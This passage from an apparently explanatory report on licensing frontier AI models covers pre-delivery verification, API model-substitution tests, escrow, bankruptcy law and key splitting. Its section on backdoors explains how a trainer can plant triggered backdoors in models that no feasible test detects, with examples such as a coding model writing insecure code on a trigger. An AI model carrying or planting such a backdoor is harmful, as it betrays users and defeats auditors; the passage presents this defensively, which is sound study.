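Remote access costs almost nothing, and most licensees will have used the developer's API before they negotiate. But *Gimme That Model!* (Amorós, Hafiz and colleagues, 2020) points out that a buyer who sends items and gets answers back cannot tell whether the answers came from a well-trained model or from people working by hand. With a language model, a dishonest seller is more likely to answer with a larger model than the one for sale.

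Amorós and colleagues propose homomorphic encryption as the remedy. The licensee encrypts its test items and sends them to the developer, which runs the model on them without being able to read them. The licensee decrypts the answers and pays if they are good enough. After receiving the weights, it runs the same items again and compares the answers. If they differ, it has evidence that the developer tested one model and delivered another.

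The licensee gets the evidence only after paying, so it would still want a bank or another trustee to hold the fee until it has made the comparison. The comparison must also allow for some differences, because the practical encryption methods replace parts of the model with approximations. Amorós and colleagues describe no implementation and don't measure how much computation the test needs. They argue that a slow test is acceptable in a sale because nobody needs an immediate answer. This is reasonable for small models, but not for one with a trillion parameters.

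DanKu removes the need to trust either side by running the test on a blockchain. Participants send their weights to a smart contract, which runs each model on the test data and pays the winner. The method is unsuitable for frontier models because anyone can read the submitted weights, and the limit on computation per transaction ruled out deep networks. Storage would also be too expensive. Kurtulmus and Daniel calculated that storing MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits that takes up less than 12 MB, would have cost about $302,500 at January 2018 prices. At that rate, storing the example's terabyte would cost about $26 billion.

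*Golden Grain* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2020) keeps the records and payment on a blockchain but runs the test in protected hardware. The seller loads its model into a protected area of its own processor and commits to it there. The test items arrive only after this commitment, so the seller cannot tune the model to them. The hardware runs the test and signs the result, and the error rates go on the blockchain along with the commitment. A buyer who is satisfied with the error rates deposits the price. The seller's hardware then checks that the key it is about to release matches the earlier commitment and encrypts the key for the buyer, and the contract pays the seller.

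The models in their experiment were small, 14 to 178 MB, because the Intel processors they used had only about 93 MB of protected memory available. A test on 38,600 images took 130 minutes for one of the smallest models and 931 minutes for the largest. The buyer's blockchain fees were about 0.0012 ether. The example model is about 5,600 times the size of their largest one, so the test would not have been feasible on that hardware.

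Protected graphics processors have since removed most of this difficulty. Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown on a single NVIDIA H100 running a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Protection reduced the number of tokens processed per second by less than 3 percent with 64 requests at once, as in a large test, and by about 15 percent with one request at a time. The developer could run the example model on a protected multi-GPU system and have the approved program hash the weights, answer the items and sign a report with the hash, the settings and the score. If the auditor encrypts the items for that program, the developer never sees them, and the licensee never sees the weights.

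Only the score should leave the hardware. A licensee that saw the model's answers could train a copy on them, and Amorós and colleagues suggest charging for each query to deter this. Weng and colleagues warn that a seller could submit one model after another until it had collected the entire test set. Their remedies include refreshing the test items regularly.

A zero-knowledge proof would rely on mathematics instead of trust in the chipmaker. The developer commits to its weights, runs the model on the test items, and proves that the committed weights produced the answers. Amorós and colleagues object that the developer has to see the test items. This matters less if the developer has to commit to the weights before seeing the items, because it then can't change the model to suit them. The auditor still can't use the same items again.

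Computing time is a bigger problem. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for checking a model's outputs, collects recent figures. A proof system published in 2025 needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. An earlier one, zkLLM, needs 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, after spending 986 seconds preparing commitments. At the 2025 rate, proving one-token answers to 1,000 multiple-choice items would take a month for the 7-billion-parameter model. If the time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the example model would take 12 years. A thousand machines could share the items and finish in under a week, but if each answer ran to 500 tokens, they would need six years. Models that use only some of their parameters for each token would need less time, but the saving would hardly change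 the conclusion. For now, protected hardware is the only one of these methods that can give a licensee a trustworthy score for a frontier model before delivery.

### Comparing the delivered model with the one demonstrated

A licensee that tried the model through an ordinary API has no hash to compare with the delivered files. It has to compare answers from the API and the delivered model to judge whether they are the same model. Researchers have studied this question mostly for API customers, who know what an open model's weights should be and suspect the service of running something cheaper. The same tests work for a licensee, which holds the delivered weights and checks them against the API.

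Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a comparison of two random samples. They gave both models the same 25 prompts, took an average of 10 answers per prompt from each, and cut the answers off at 50 tokens. They then counted at how many positions two answers to the same prompt have the same token. If *k* stands for this count, *x* and *x′* for answers from one model, and *y* and *y′* for answers from the other, the distance between the models is

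E[*k*(*x*, *x′*)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y′*)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)],

where E is the average over all pairs. Two copies of the same model should resemble each other as much as each resembles itself, so the distance should be close to zero. To find out whether a measured distance is too large for chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and see how often the shuffled samples are as far apart.

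In simulations, this test detected a median of 77.4 percent of altered models, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The alterations included compression to 8 and 4 bits and watermarks that a provider adds to its text. In a further experiment, the test detected additional training more than half the time, even after only 42 training steps. Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services for Llama models in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of the published weights.

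Compressed copies have proved harder to catch than these figures suggest. Gao and colleagues had much less success at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. Cai and colleagues tried the same test on 8-bit versions of Llama models, and it caught fewer than 20 percent of the smaller ones. It worked better on the larger ones, but did no better than chance when the provider drew only a fifth of its answers from the compressed copy and the rest from the genuine model. They also trained classifiers on 10,000 texts from each version, and these were right about half the time, no better than random guessing.

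Mixing models is mainly a problem with API services. A licensee that holds the files knows that one model produces all of its answers, but the developer could still have mixed models behind the API during the demonstration.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that gets more information from each API request. For each prompt, the test takes one answer from the API and many, typically 100, from the local model. It scores each answer by how far down the local model's list of likely tokens the answer's tokens come, then ranks the API's answer among the local ones. If the models are the same, the API's answer is equally likely to have any rank, so if it keeps ranking near one end, the models differ. The prompts can look like ordinary questions, so a dishonest provider cannot easily recognise the audit and switch to the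 genuine model. Zhu and colleagues report that their test caught more substitutions than the one by Gao and colleagues in every setting they tried, including 4-bit compression.

Both tests assume that the two models run with the same settings, but a licensee often cannot know the settings behind a developer's API. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusted both tests to tolerate unknown but legitimate differences, such as a different temperature or a hidden system prompt (standing instructions that the provider adds to each request). Neither adjusted test ever detected a service that answered 10 percent of 200 requests with another model.

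TokenRhythm's own test measures how surprising each API answer is under the local model. It adjusts for settings that shift all the answers together, then counts the answers that are still very surprising. With 200 requests, it flagged honest services at most 6.9 percent of the time and caught a 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It caught nothing in one of the other three, where the substitute was an earlier version of the same model. The test also treats 8-bit copies as honest, so it would not help a licensee that suspects excessive compression.

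Statistical tests are weak because a language model can give many acceptable answers to the same prompt. Karvonen and colleagues removed most of this freedom by fixing the random numbers. Inference software commonly chooses a token by adding random noise to the model's score for each candidate and taking the highest total,

*z*(*i*) = ℓ(*i*) + *T* · *g*(*i*),

where ℓ(*i*) is the model's score for token *i*, *T* is the temperature and *g*(*i*) is noise computed from a starting number called the seed. Two machines with the same weights, settings and seed add the same noise, so they should choose the same token except where rounding tips a close decision. In the experiments, more than 98 percent of tokens matched. Where they don't, the checker measures how far the claimed token fell short of the one it would have chosen itself.

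This test separated 4-bit copies from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Smaller deviations, such as storing some of the model's working data at 8 bits, took up to a few thousand tokens to detect. The test also worked less well when the two sides used different types of graphics processor. For one model, the resulting rounding differences were large enough to hide a change in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

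For a licence, this suggests a simple addition to the demonstration. The licensee chooses the prompts, and the developer returns the answers with the seed and all the settings, and signs the record. After delivery, the licensee feeds the recorded text through its own copy and checks each token. With a few minutes' computing, checking a few thousand tokens would probably expose a copy compressed to half the promised precision. If the developer ran a better model for the demonstration than the one it delivered, the licensee could use the signed record as evidence. The contract should name the type of processor used in the demonstration.

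The licensee can compare probabilities as well as tokens if the API supplies them. The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) requests only one token at a time and compares the average log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to the most likely tokens). Cai and colleagues consider such comparisons the strongest software check, though the values vary slightly between machines. In March 2025, OpenAI returned log probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens and Anthropic returned none, so the licensee may have to negotiate for them.

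A licensee that can read the weights can also check their values. If the developer had compressed the model to 4 bits and then converted it back, the file would be the promised size, but each block of weights that shared a scale would contain at most 16 different values. A short program would detect this.

Passing any of these tests is weaker evidence than failing one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test by Gao and colleagues to unofficial API services, cautions that a pass does not certify the service as faithful, because the test covers only the prompts the auditor tried. A model altered to misbehave on one rare phrase would pass all of these tests.

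### Proving how the developer trained the model

Some licensees also care about parts of a model's history that test scores do not reveal. A hospital may need to know that the developer did not train on stolen patient records, and a government may want assurance that no outside company had access to the training run.

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way for a developer to show that it trained a model. The developer saves the model's weights at intervals during training and logs the order of the data and the training settings. A verifier picks some of the intervals, repeats the training from the saved weights at the start of each, and checks that the result is close to the saved weights at the end. Someone who stole a finished model would not have these records, and faking them convincingly should take at least as much computation as training.

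Rounding makes exact repetition impossible, so the verifier has to accept small differences, which forgers can exploit. *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang et al., 2023) describes reproducible ways to create false logs that pass the check. The log for a frontier model would also be enormous. Each saved copy of the example model, with its optimizer state, would take up at least 9 TB, so a thousand copies would take up at least 9,000 TB. The verifier would also need the training data, many processors and readable weights, so the licensee could not do the check, but an auditor whom the developer trusts could.

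Zero-knowledge proofs can show that the developer followed the stated procedure on data it had committed to, without revealing the data or the weights. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated this for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. Proving each training step, on a batch of 16 images, took about 15 minutes. The example model has 100,000 times as many parameters, and training it would take a great many steps on far larger batches.

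None of these methods appears to have been demonstrated at the scale of a frontier model. A developer could instead train inside protected hardware, which would sign a record of the program, the hash of the data and the resulting weights. The developer would have to do this from the start of training, because nobody can add such a record to an existing model. Most licensees will therefore have to rely on signed statements, an auditor's review of the developer's logs, and the threat of a lawsuit if the statements are false. Even a perfect proof would establish only that the developer used the data it committed to, and it would still be valid if someone had planted harmful examples in that data.

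### Backdoors that no test can find

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. A coding model might, for example, write secure programs except when a particular company's name appears in the request. An acceptance test is unlikely to include the trigger. If a model behaves well on 1,000 random items, the tester can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves on fewer than about 0.3 percent of such items. That doesn't rule out a trigger that occurs once in a billion requests, and the calculation doesn't apply when an attacker chooses the input.

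More testing does not solve this in general. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can build backdoors that no feasible test will find. They studied classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, and gave two ways to build such backdoors.

One type of backdoor works with any classifier. The trainer adds a hidden part that reads some details of the input as a message with a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the trainer wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. The trainer, who holds the private key, can slightly change almost any input so that it carries a valid signature. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, and seeing other people's triggered inputs does not help the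 tester make new ones. A tester who can read the weights might notice the hidden part, although it would be hard to find among a trillion parameters.

The other construction stays hidden even from an inspector who fully examines the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple training method that begins by choosing a large set of random numbers. A dishonest trainer draws these numbers from a distribution that contains a secret pattern, then trains the model in the normal way. The inspector would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to distinguish these numbers from ordinary random ones.

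Both proofs assume that certain problems have no efficient solution, as does nearly all modern cryptography. The construction that survives inspection covers only certain simple networks with one trained layer, and the 2022 proof doesn't extend to the far deeper networks behind frontier language models. The result also doesn't imply that every backdoor is undetectable. Searching for backdoors is still worthwhile, because most attackers will use cruder methods than these and a search may well find their work. But a licensee can't treat an unsuccessful search as proof that a model has no backdoor. A developer that promises a model "free of backdoors" may be unable to verify this itself if one of its employees or suppliers planted one.

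One remedy is to require the trainer to use random numbers it did not choose, and to prove that it used them, which defeats the construction based on rigged numbers. This again requires evidence from the time of training. Further training by the licensee is less reliable, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can make a backdoor persist through the usual training method. They also describe a defence for when the model is in use, which runs it on several copies of each input with random noise added and combines the answers, so that a trigger no longer has its effect. This suits images, where a little noise does no harm, but changing random words in a contract or a computer program could change its meaning.

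Once a language model is finished, the licensee can only limit the damage a backdoor could do. It can run the model without internet access, give it only the files and permissions each task needs, and have a person or an unrelated model check its work before anything important depends on it. A backdoor that makes the model write flawed code does less damage if someone else reviews the code, and one that makes it send out confidential data does none if the machine has no outside connection.

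## Escrow agreements and the conditions for release

A model that passes its acceptance test can still stop working for the licensee if the developer goes out of business. A licensee with readable weights can keep using the model, but one that runs an encrypted copy needs the developer's key broker, and an API customer needs the developer's servers. Software customers have long faced this problem and have addressed it with three-party agreements, in which an escrow agent holds a copy of the developer's program for the customer. At least two established agents, Escode and Codekeeper, now accept AI models.

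### What the developer deposits

Escode's *What is Software Escrow?* (2026) lists the weights, the training settings, a description of how the training data was structured and cleaned, details of the processors and software versions the model needs, and access keys for any outside model it relies on as the contents of an AI deposit. According to Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow*, standard escrow agreements don't usually cover weights, training data or collections of prompts, so the parties have to write much of the list themselves.

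According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend's *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements*, a deposit should contain everything a reasonably technical person needs to run, maintain and modify the software independently. To run the example model, the licensee needs every file in the signed manifest, the inference code and the decoding settings. To modify it, the licensee also needs training code. Escode's list includes a description of the training data but not the data itself, so the licensee could fine-tune the model but not retrain it from scratch.

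The developer has to update the deposit as the product changes. Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* (2021), a US contract for software that runs on the developer's servers, gives the developer twenty business days after signing to make the first deposit and requires a new copy after each release. Codekeeper's *AI escrow* promises a daily update and a monthly check. Daily copying adds little for weights, which change only when the developer issues a new version. But a developer can easily forget a deposit and leave the agent with an outdated model. To prevent this, the licence could make payment for each update conditional on a receipt signed by the agent that includes the new manifest's hash.

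Someone must also check that the deposit works. Escode sells several levels of verification, from a test that the files are intact and free of malware to a full rebuild of the product or a simulated failure of the vendor. It quotes £1,500 to more than £15,000. Whereas rebuilding ordinary software means compiling the source code, rebuilding the example model means loading a terabyte of weights onto a suitable server and running an acceptance test. This could cost more than Escode's usual range, and it requires readable weights. An agent with only an encrypted copy can check the hashes but cannot test the model.

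An escrow agent may not guarantee the deposits it tests. Escrow London can demand a new deposit within 30 days if it finds the old one incomplete, but under its template, its tests are no warranty that the materials are accurate, complete or usable.

### The developer becomes insolvent

If the developer of the example model voluntarily files for bankruptcy and the licensee's contract uses Escrow London's template, the filing is immediately an event of default. If creditors file the petition and the developer opposes it, the event occurs only if the petition hasn't been dismissed after 60 days. The other events of default are a serious failure of support that the developer doesn't fix within ten business days of a warning, the end of the developer's business, and a sale of the product to a company that won't offer similar protection.

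The licensee decides to act two business days after the filing. If everyone then takes as long as the template allows, events run as follows:

| Business days after the filing | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer files for bankruptcy |
| 2 | An officer of the licensee sends the agent a notarised declaration, and the agent emails it to the developer |
| 12 | The developer's time to object runs out |
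| 22, if nobody objected | The agent must have handed over the deposit |
| 22, if the developer objected on day 12 | The licensee's time to request arbitration runs out |
| 32 | Both sides must have sent the arbitrator their written evidence |
| No fixed day | The arbitrator decides, and the agent releases the deposit if the licensee wins |

Even without an objection, the licensee may wait about a month for release. If its encrypted copy runs on a 72-hour lease and the developer's broker shuts down on the day of the filing, the model will stop within three days, leaving the licensee without it for almost four weeks. The lease should therefore last longer than the release procedure, or an independent broker should keep renewing it while a release request is pending.

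To object, the developer only needs an official to certify that the event didn't happen or that the developer has put it right. The agent doesn't investigate, because the template frees it from any duty to check the facts in either side's statements. It keeps the deposit until both sides instruct it otherwise or an arbitrator rules. The arbitrator works from documents, without a hearing, and decides only whether an event of default existed when the developer objected. The losing side pays the arbitrator. A developer that has filed for bankruptcy would probably lose, since the filing is a public record, but its objection would still delay the release by several weeks. The parties could agree on a two-day objection period for events that a court record proves.

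The agent can also refuse to release anything until its fees are paid. If someone threatens to sue the agent, the template allows it to hand the deposit to a court clerk and leave the rival claimants to resolve their dispute there. Few courts can securely store a terabyte of unencrypted frontier weights, so the parties should limit this clause to an encrypted copy.

Some of the rights the licensee would receive also suit ordinary software better than weights. Escrow London's template lets the licensee take ownership of the developer's cloud accounts. That could be reasonable for a small product with one customer, but a frontier developer's accounts may contain other models and data from thousands of customers. The template also grants a "freely sublicensable" licence to the released material, though only to continue the service the licensee had. A developer would prefer the narrower licence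 Escode describes, which limits the licensee to internal use and bans resale.

### What section 365(n) protects

A bankruptcy court can upset these arrangements. In the United States, a bankruptcy trustee, or the bankrupt company acting as its own trustee, may reject a contract that both sides still have to perform. In 1985 a federal appeals court ruled that a licensee lost its right to a technology when the bankrupt licensor rejected the licence. Congress responded in 1988 with section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code. The Senate Judiciary Committee said the section was meant to make clear that rejection could not unilaterally cut off a licensee's right to use the licensed property.

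If the trustee rejects the licence, the licensee can either treat it as ended and claim damages alongside the other creditors, or retain its rights to the intellectual property, including any exclusivity, and keep paying royalties (Cooley, *Protecting IP Rights From A Licensor's Bankruptcy*, 2009). Under *Public Law 100-506* (U.S. Congress, 1988), those rights last for the rest of the contract and any extension the licensee is entitled to.

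The licensee also needs the actual files. The statute covers any "embodiment" of the intellectual property. Skadden (2010), citing the Senate report, describes an embodiment as a tangible object that records the property, such as a book, a blueprint or electronic media. A disk of weights seems to fit. The trustee must hand over an embodiment it holds if the licensee asks and the contract provides for it. A licensee whose contract promises only an encrypted copy therefore can't use section 365(n) to demand readable weights.

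The trustee must also not interfere with a contractual right to obtain the material from someone else, such as an escrow agent. This protection applies even before the trustee decides whether to reject the licence. It also covers agreements supplementary to the licence, so Escrow London's template is worded as one. The Code's definition of intellectual property includes trade secrets, so weights that the developer has kept secret probably qualify. A customer that has bought only API access is in a weaker position, because it may have no licence to any intellectual property.

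Section 365(n) preserves the licensee's rights as they stood immediately before the bankruptcy case began. If the developer finishes a better version a month later, the licensee has no claim to it under this section. The trustee doesn't have to fix bugs, train the licensee's staff or supply computing power. Frontier models become outdated quickly, so a licensee that keeps its rights for five years may have little use for them after two.

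The licensee may also pay for services it no longer gets. Suppose a licence costs $10 million a year, of which $4 million is for support. If the contract calls the whole sum a royalty, the licensee may owe $10 million a year for the weights alone. FindLaw's *Bankruptcy Code Section 365(n) Protects Licensees Right to Continued Use* therefore advises licensees to state payments for maintenance, training and development separately. The licensee also cannot deduct the missing support from what it pays, because it must waive its rights of set-off, as Skadden notes. A licensee that paid the whole fee in advance avoids most of this problem.

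Selling a model doesn't necessarily end its licence. CellNet Data Systems sold its intellectual property during bankruptcy but left certain licences out of the sale, then rejected them. The licensee chose to keep its rights, and both CellNet and the buyer claimed the royalties. Nygaard, writing for a federal appeals court, ruled that they belonged to CellNet. A licensee may therefore have to pay one company for weights that another now owns, and neither company may be willing to help the licensee run them.

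The licensee has to arrange its own help with using the released model. EscrowTech's *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* warns that a customer may lack the know-how to use what it receives. Escrow London's deposit form has fields for the names and contact details of the people who understand the product, whom the licensee could try to hire. The licensee could also reserve enough servers in advance to run the model, since finding a rack of suitable GPUs at a month's notice may be harder than getting the weights.

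### The position in England

English law has no equivalent of section 365(n). A liquidator, who winds up an insolvent company, can disclaim an unprofitable contract, leaving the other party to claim for its loss as a creditor. An administrator, who tries to rescue the company or sell its business, cannot disclaim contracts but can stop performing them or sell the intellectual property. Whether a buyer must then respect the licence depends partly on which rights protect the weights, and English courts have not settled which rights do.

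The escrow agreement matters more in England as a result, because the deposit is already outside the liquidator's control and the agent owes the licensee its own contractual duty. The British version of Escrow London's *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template* sets the same twenty-business-day limit for the first deposit and requires a new copy after each release.

English courts can refuse to enforce a term that removes an asset from a company because it has become insolvent. An escrow release is less exposed to this rule than a transfer of ownership, because the developer keeps its copy of the model and still owns it. The parties can reduce the risk further by granting the licence when they sign and postponing only the delivery of the files. They could also add a release condition that doesn't depend on insolvency, such as ten days without service.

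### Conditions and who can verify them

The three standard triggers are a breach of the licence, the end of normal business, and bankruptcy, according to Escode's *Please Release my Escrow* (2021). Almost every agreement that reaches Escode for legal review changes them. The parties may choose any condition that the agent can validate independently, as Codekeeper's *The Ultimate Guide to Software and Source Code Escrow* (2022) puts it, but some conditions are much easier to validate than others:

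| Condition | Evidence | Who can confirm it | Likely dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | A reliable clock | A program | Hardly any |
| Payment | A bank's confirmation or a blockchain record | A bank or a program | Partial or reversed payments |
| Insolvency | A court filing | Anyone who can search the court's records | A petition that the developer opposes |
| A regulator's approval | A signed decision | The regulator | Approval with conditions, or an appeal |
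| Discontinued service | Logs of failed requests | An independent monitor | Whether the failure is temporary, and who caused it |
| A passed security audit | A report against a named standard | An auditor both sides accept | The scope of the audit, and changes made since |
| An expert judgement | A reasoned decision | A panel | What the condition means |

A smart contract can verify the date and a payment on its own blockchain, as in the contingent payment protocols. It can't check court records or inspect a data centre, so someone has to report those facts to it. A false report would also release the key.

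An audit usually protects the developer, which won't release the key until the licensee's site has passed. The contract should name the standard and the auditor, and set a maximum age for the audit report. If the licensee replaces half its servers after the audit, the auditor should inspect the site again.

Insolvency is easy to prove but may be a poor reason to release weights. A developer reorganising under court protection can serve its customers normally for years, and it would be harder to rescue if it had to release its main asset to every licensee on the day it filed. A better condition requires two events, such as a bankruptcy filing and five consecutive days without service, so that the weights stay in escrow while the developer is still serving its customers.

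Service can also stop while the developer is solvent. *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models*, by the law firm Bristows, discusses such a case, which followed a US government decision. It observes that most AI vendors' standard terms leave customers with all the risk of such an event. An escrow agreement would not help them if it allowed release only for insolvency or breach. It might help if it also covered any long interruption, unless the government's decision made the release unlawful too or the weights needed an export licence. Escrow London's template excuses the agent from acting for as long as the law forbids it.

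### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft tried to make some valuable rights depend on expert judgement. Their 2019 contract defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work." *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the definition became public through exhibits in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. "Most economically valuable work" leaves much room for dispute, and for years OpenAI had the final say. The Information reported that OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access if its own board decided that the technology had reached AGI.

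A 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI by a profit figure. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a report that AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. An accountant can check profits already earned, but whether a system could generate them in future is a matter of opinion.

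Under the agreement that Microsoft (2025) announced in October 2025, OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Until AGI, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and OpenAI's API would remain exclusive to Microsoft's Azure cloud. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.

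Microsoft's rights to models and products ran through 2032 whether or not anyone declared AGI. Microsoft specified that the research category excluded weights, architecture and inference code, except for models that OpenAI intended only for research or internal use. So for most weights, the companies had set a date for Microsoft's rights to end, and left the panel to decide mainly about exclusivity, research methods and money.

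The panel would have had a hard job, because even experts independent of both companies might have had no standard to apply. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that the companies had not disclosed the panel's members, its criteria or what they meant by AGI, and that their chief executives made clear in a joint podcast that they had no shared definition. The companies also had opposing incentives, since OpenAI could end its revenue-sharing obligation by proving it had achieved AGI, while Microsoft would gain if the panel refused to confirm the claim.

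Microsoft and OpenAI said in February 2026 that the contractual definition and process for AGI had not changed. Two months later they amended the agreement. Microsoft said its licence for models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would pay its revenue share through 2030, at the same percentage and up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both take those words to mean that the AGI clause is no longer in effect. This is a reasonable inference, though Microsoft's announcement mentions neither the panel nor the research rights.

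The April terms still applied in late October 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Microsoft received $10 billion from OpenAI in the quarter ending in September, though it didn't separate revenue sharing from cloud services. With sums this large at stake, both companies might prefer fixed dates to a panel's decision.

A licence that has to rely on an expert panel should at least specify how the panel is appointed, what test it applies, what evidence it can demand, and when it must decide. It also needs to specify what happens if the panel misses the deadline or can't agree. The October agreement had such a fallback for research rights, which would have expired after 2030 even without a decision from the panel.

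### Splitting the key among custodians

A release condition with a reliable verifier is useful only if the custodian has neither lost the key nor let someone else take it. Threshold sharing reduces both risks by splitting the key into *n* shares, so that any *k* of them restore it and fewer than *k* reveal nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979.

The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and *k* points determine a polynomial of degree *k* − 1. To require three shares, the developer makes the secret *s* the constant term of a quadratic and picks the other two coefficients at random:

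*f*(*x*) = *s* + *ax* + *bx*² (mod *p*).

"Mod *p*" means the developer keeps only the remainder after dividing by a prime number *p*. Each custodian gets one point on the curve.

Take *p* = 31, a secret of 12, and random coefficients *a* = 7 and *b* = 5. The five shares are

*f*(1) = 24, *f*(2) = 15, *f*(3) = 16, *f*(4) = 27, *f*(5) = 17.

For instance, *f*(4) is 12 + 28 + 80 = 120, which leaves a remainder of 27. Suppose custodians 1, 2 and 3 meet to restore the secret. The formula for the value of a quadratic at zero, given its values at 1, 2 and 3, is

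*s* = 3*f*(1) − 3*f*(2) + *f*(3) = 72 − 45 + 16 = 43,

and 43 leaves a remainder of 12. Custodians 1, 3 and 4 would use different multipliers, 2*f*(1) − 2*f*(3) + *f*(4), and also get 43.

If only custodians 1 and 2 meet, they know that the secret is 27 + *f*(3), but they don't know *f*(3). Each of its 31 possible values gives a different secret, and all are equally likely, so they learn nothing about the secret from their two shares, and a faster computer wouldn't help. The same method works for a real 256-bit key, with a prime slightly larger than 2²⁵⁶ and shares of about 32 bytes each.

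Now suppose that each of five custodians has an independent 5 percent chance of losing its share during the life of the agreement. The key is lost only if at least three of them do:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116.

That's about 0.12 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single custodian. A thief also needs three shares, so if each has a 5 percent chance of being stolen, the chance that the thief gets the key is again about 0.12 percent.

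The chances of loss and theft are equal only because restoring the key takes three of the five shares. If it took two, the chance of loss would fall to about 0.003 percent, but the chance of theft would rise to 2.3 percent. If it took four, the chance of loss would be 2.3 percent and the chance of theft about 0.003 percent. A developer that fears theft more than loss will want to require four shares, while a licensee whose business depends on the model will want to require two.

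This arithmetic assumes that custodians fail independently, which may not be true. Five custodians could store their shares with the same cloud company, buy the same faulty security device or answer to the same court. A 1 percent chance of a single event destroying every share would raise the overall risk of loss from 0.12 percent to about 1.1 percent. The parties should choose custodians in different countries, with different suppliers and different owners. Even custodians that judge the release condition separately can make the same mistake if they all rely on the same forged document. Any three can also conspire to restore the key even if the condition has not occurred.

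The whole key also exists in one place at least twice, when the developer creates it and when the custodians restore it. Both steps could take place inside protected hardware. A careless or dishonest custodian might contribute a false share, which would produce a wrong key without warning. The developer should therefore publish the key's hash in advance. The custodians can then check the restored key against the hash and, if it doesn't match, try other combinations of three shares.

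### The deposit as a target

A developer may object that every deposit creates another place from which the weights can be stolen. If the developer and an escrow agent each hold readable weights, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft is 9.75 percent. The agent may also be easier to steal from, because it earns very little for guarding the model. Escode quotes annual fees of £1,400 to £1,850, and Escrow London's template limits the agent's liability to the annual fees. An agent that combined those terms could lose a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and owe less than £2,000.

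The simplest solution is to deposit only the decryption key with the escrow agent. The licensee already has the terabyte of encrypted weights, and the agent stores a 32-byte key that is useless without them. This requires changes to the standard paperwork, because Escrow London's deposit form calls for encryption keys together with the materials they open. The agent can no longer test the model, so an auditor has to test it before the developer encrypts it. Each new version also needs a new key in escrow. A thief who breaks into both the licensee and the agent would still get the weights.

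Splitting the key among five custodians means a thief can no longer get it from the escrow agent alone, but it requires more contracts and slows release. If each custodian allowed ten business days for objections and these periods started at different times, the licensee could wait well over a month. The custodians can avoid this delay by sharing one procedure, with one notice and one arbitrator.

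Once enough custodians agree to a release, they can send the key to verified hardware instead of to the licensee's staff, so the staff still can't read the weights. A related arrangement, called an "escrow VPC" (virtual private cloud), already exists. sysdesign-wiki's *Escrow VPC for LLM serving*, which summarises a post by the messaging company Slack, describes keeping an outside provider's weights in a cloud environment that the customer controls. The provider can't see the customer's data, and the customer can't read the weights.

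An escrow agreement that releases the key only into protected hardware protects the developer best and the licensee least. The licensee can run the model but can't repair it, fine-tune it or move it to a new kind of processor. If the developer has closed and nobody else can approve new firmware, the next security update may permanently stop the model from running. The agreement should therefore give an independent company the authority to approve updates, and enough money to do so for the rest of the licence.

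## Transporting the weights and keeping them in custody

An escrow agent's 32-byte key is useful to the licensee only if the terabyte of encrypted weights has already reached the licensee or another custodian. The developer can send the encrypted weights over a network or have someone carry them on a drive.

### Network or courier

Sending weights over a network is usually faster than sending them by courier. The example model takes about 13 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second, and a little over two hours at 1 gigabit per second. It fits on a portable solid-state drive, but copying it at 500 MB per second takes about 33 minutes at each end. With a ten-hour journey in between, the drive is no faster than a 200-megabit-per-second connection, which many offices have. If part of the file arrives damaged, the developer can resend that part over the network immediately, while a courier has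 to make another trip.

Sending the weights on a drive by courier lets both sides keep them on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to outside networks. Sending a terabyte of weights over a network requires a server that can transmit that much data to outside machines, and a thief who took control of the server could use it to steal the weights. The licensee's receiving machine also has to accept connections from outside.

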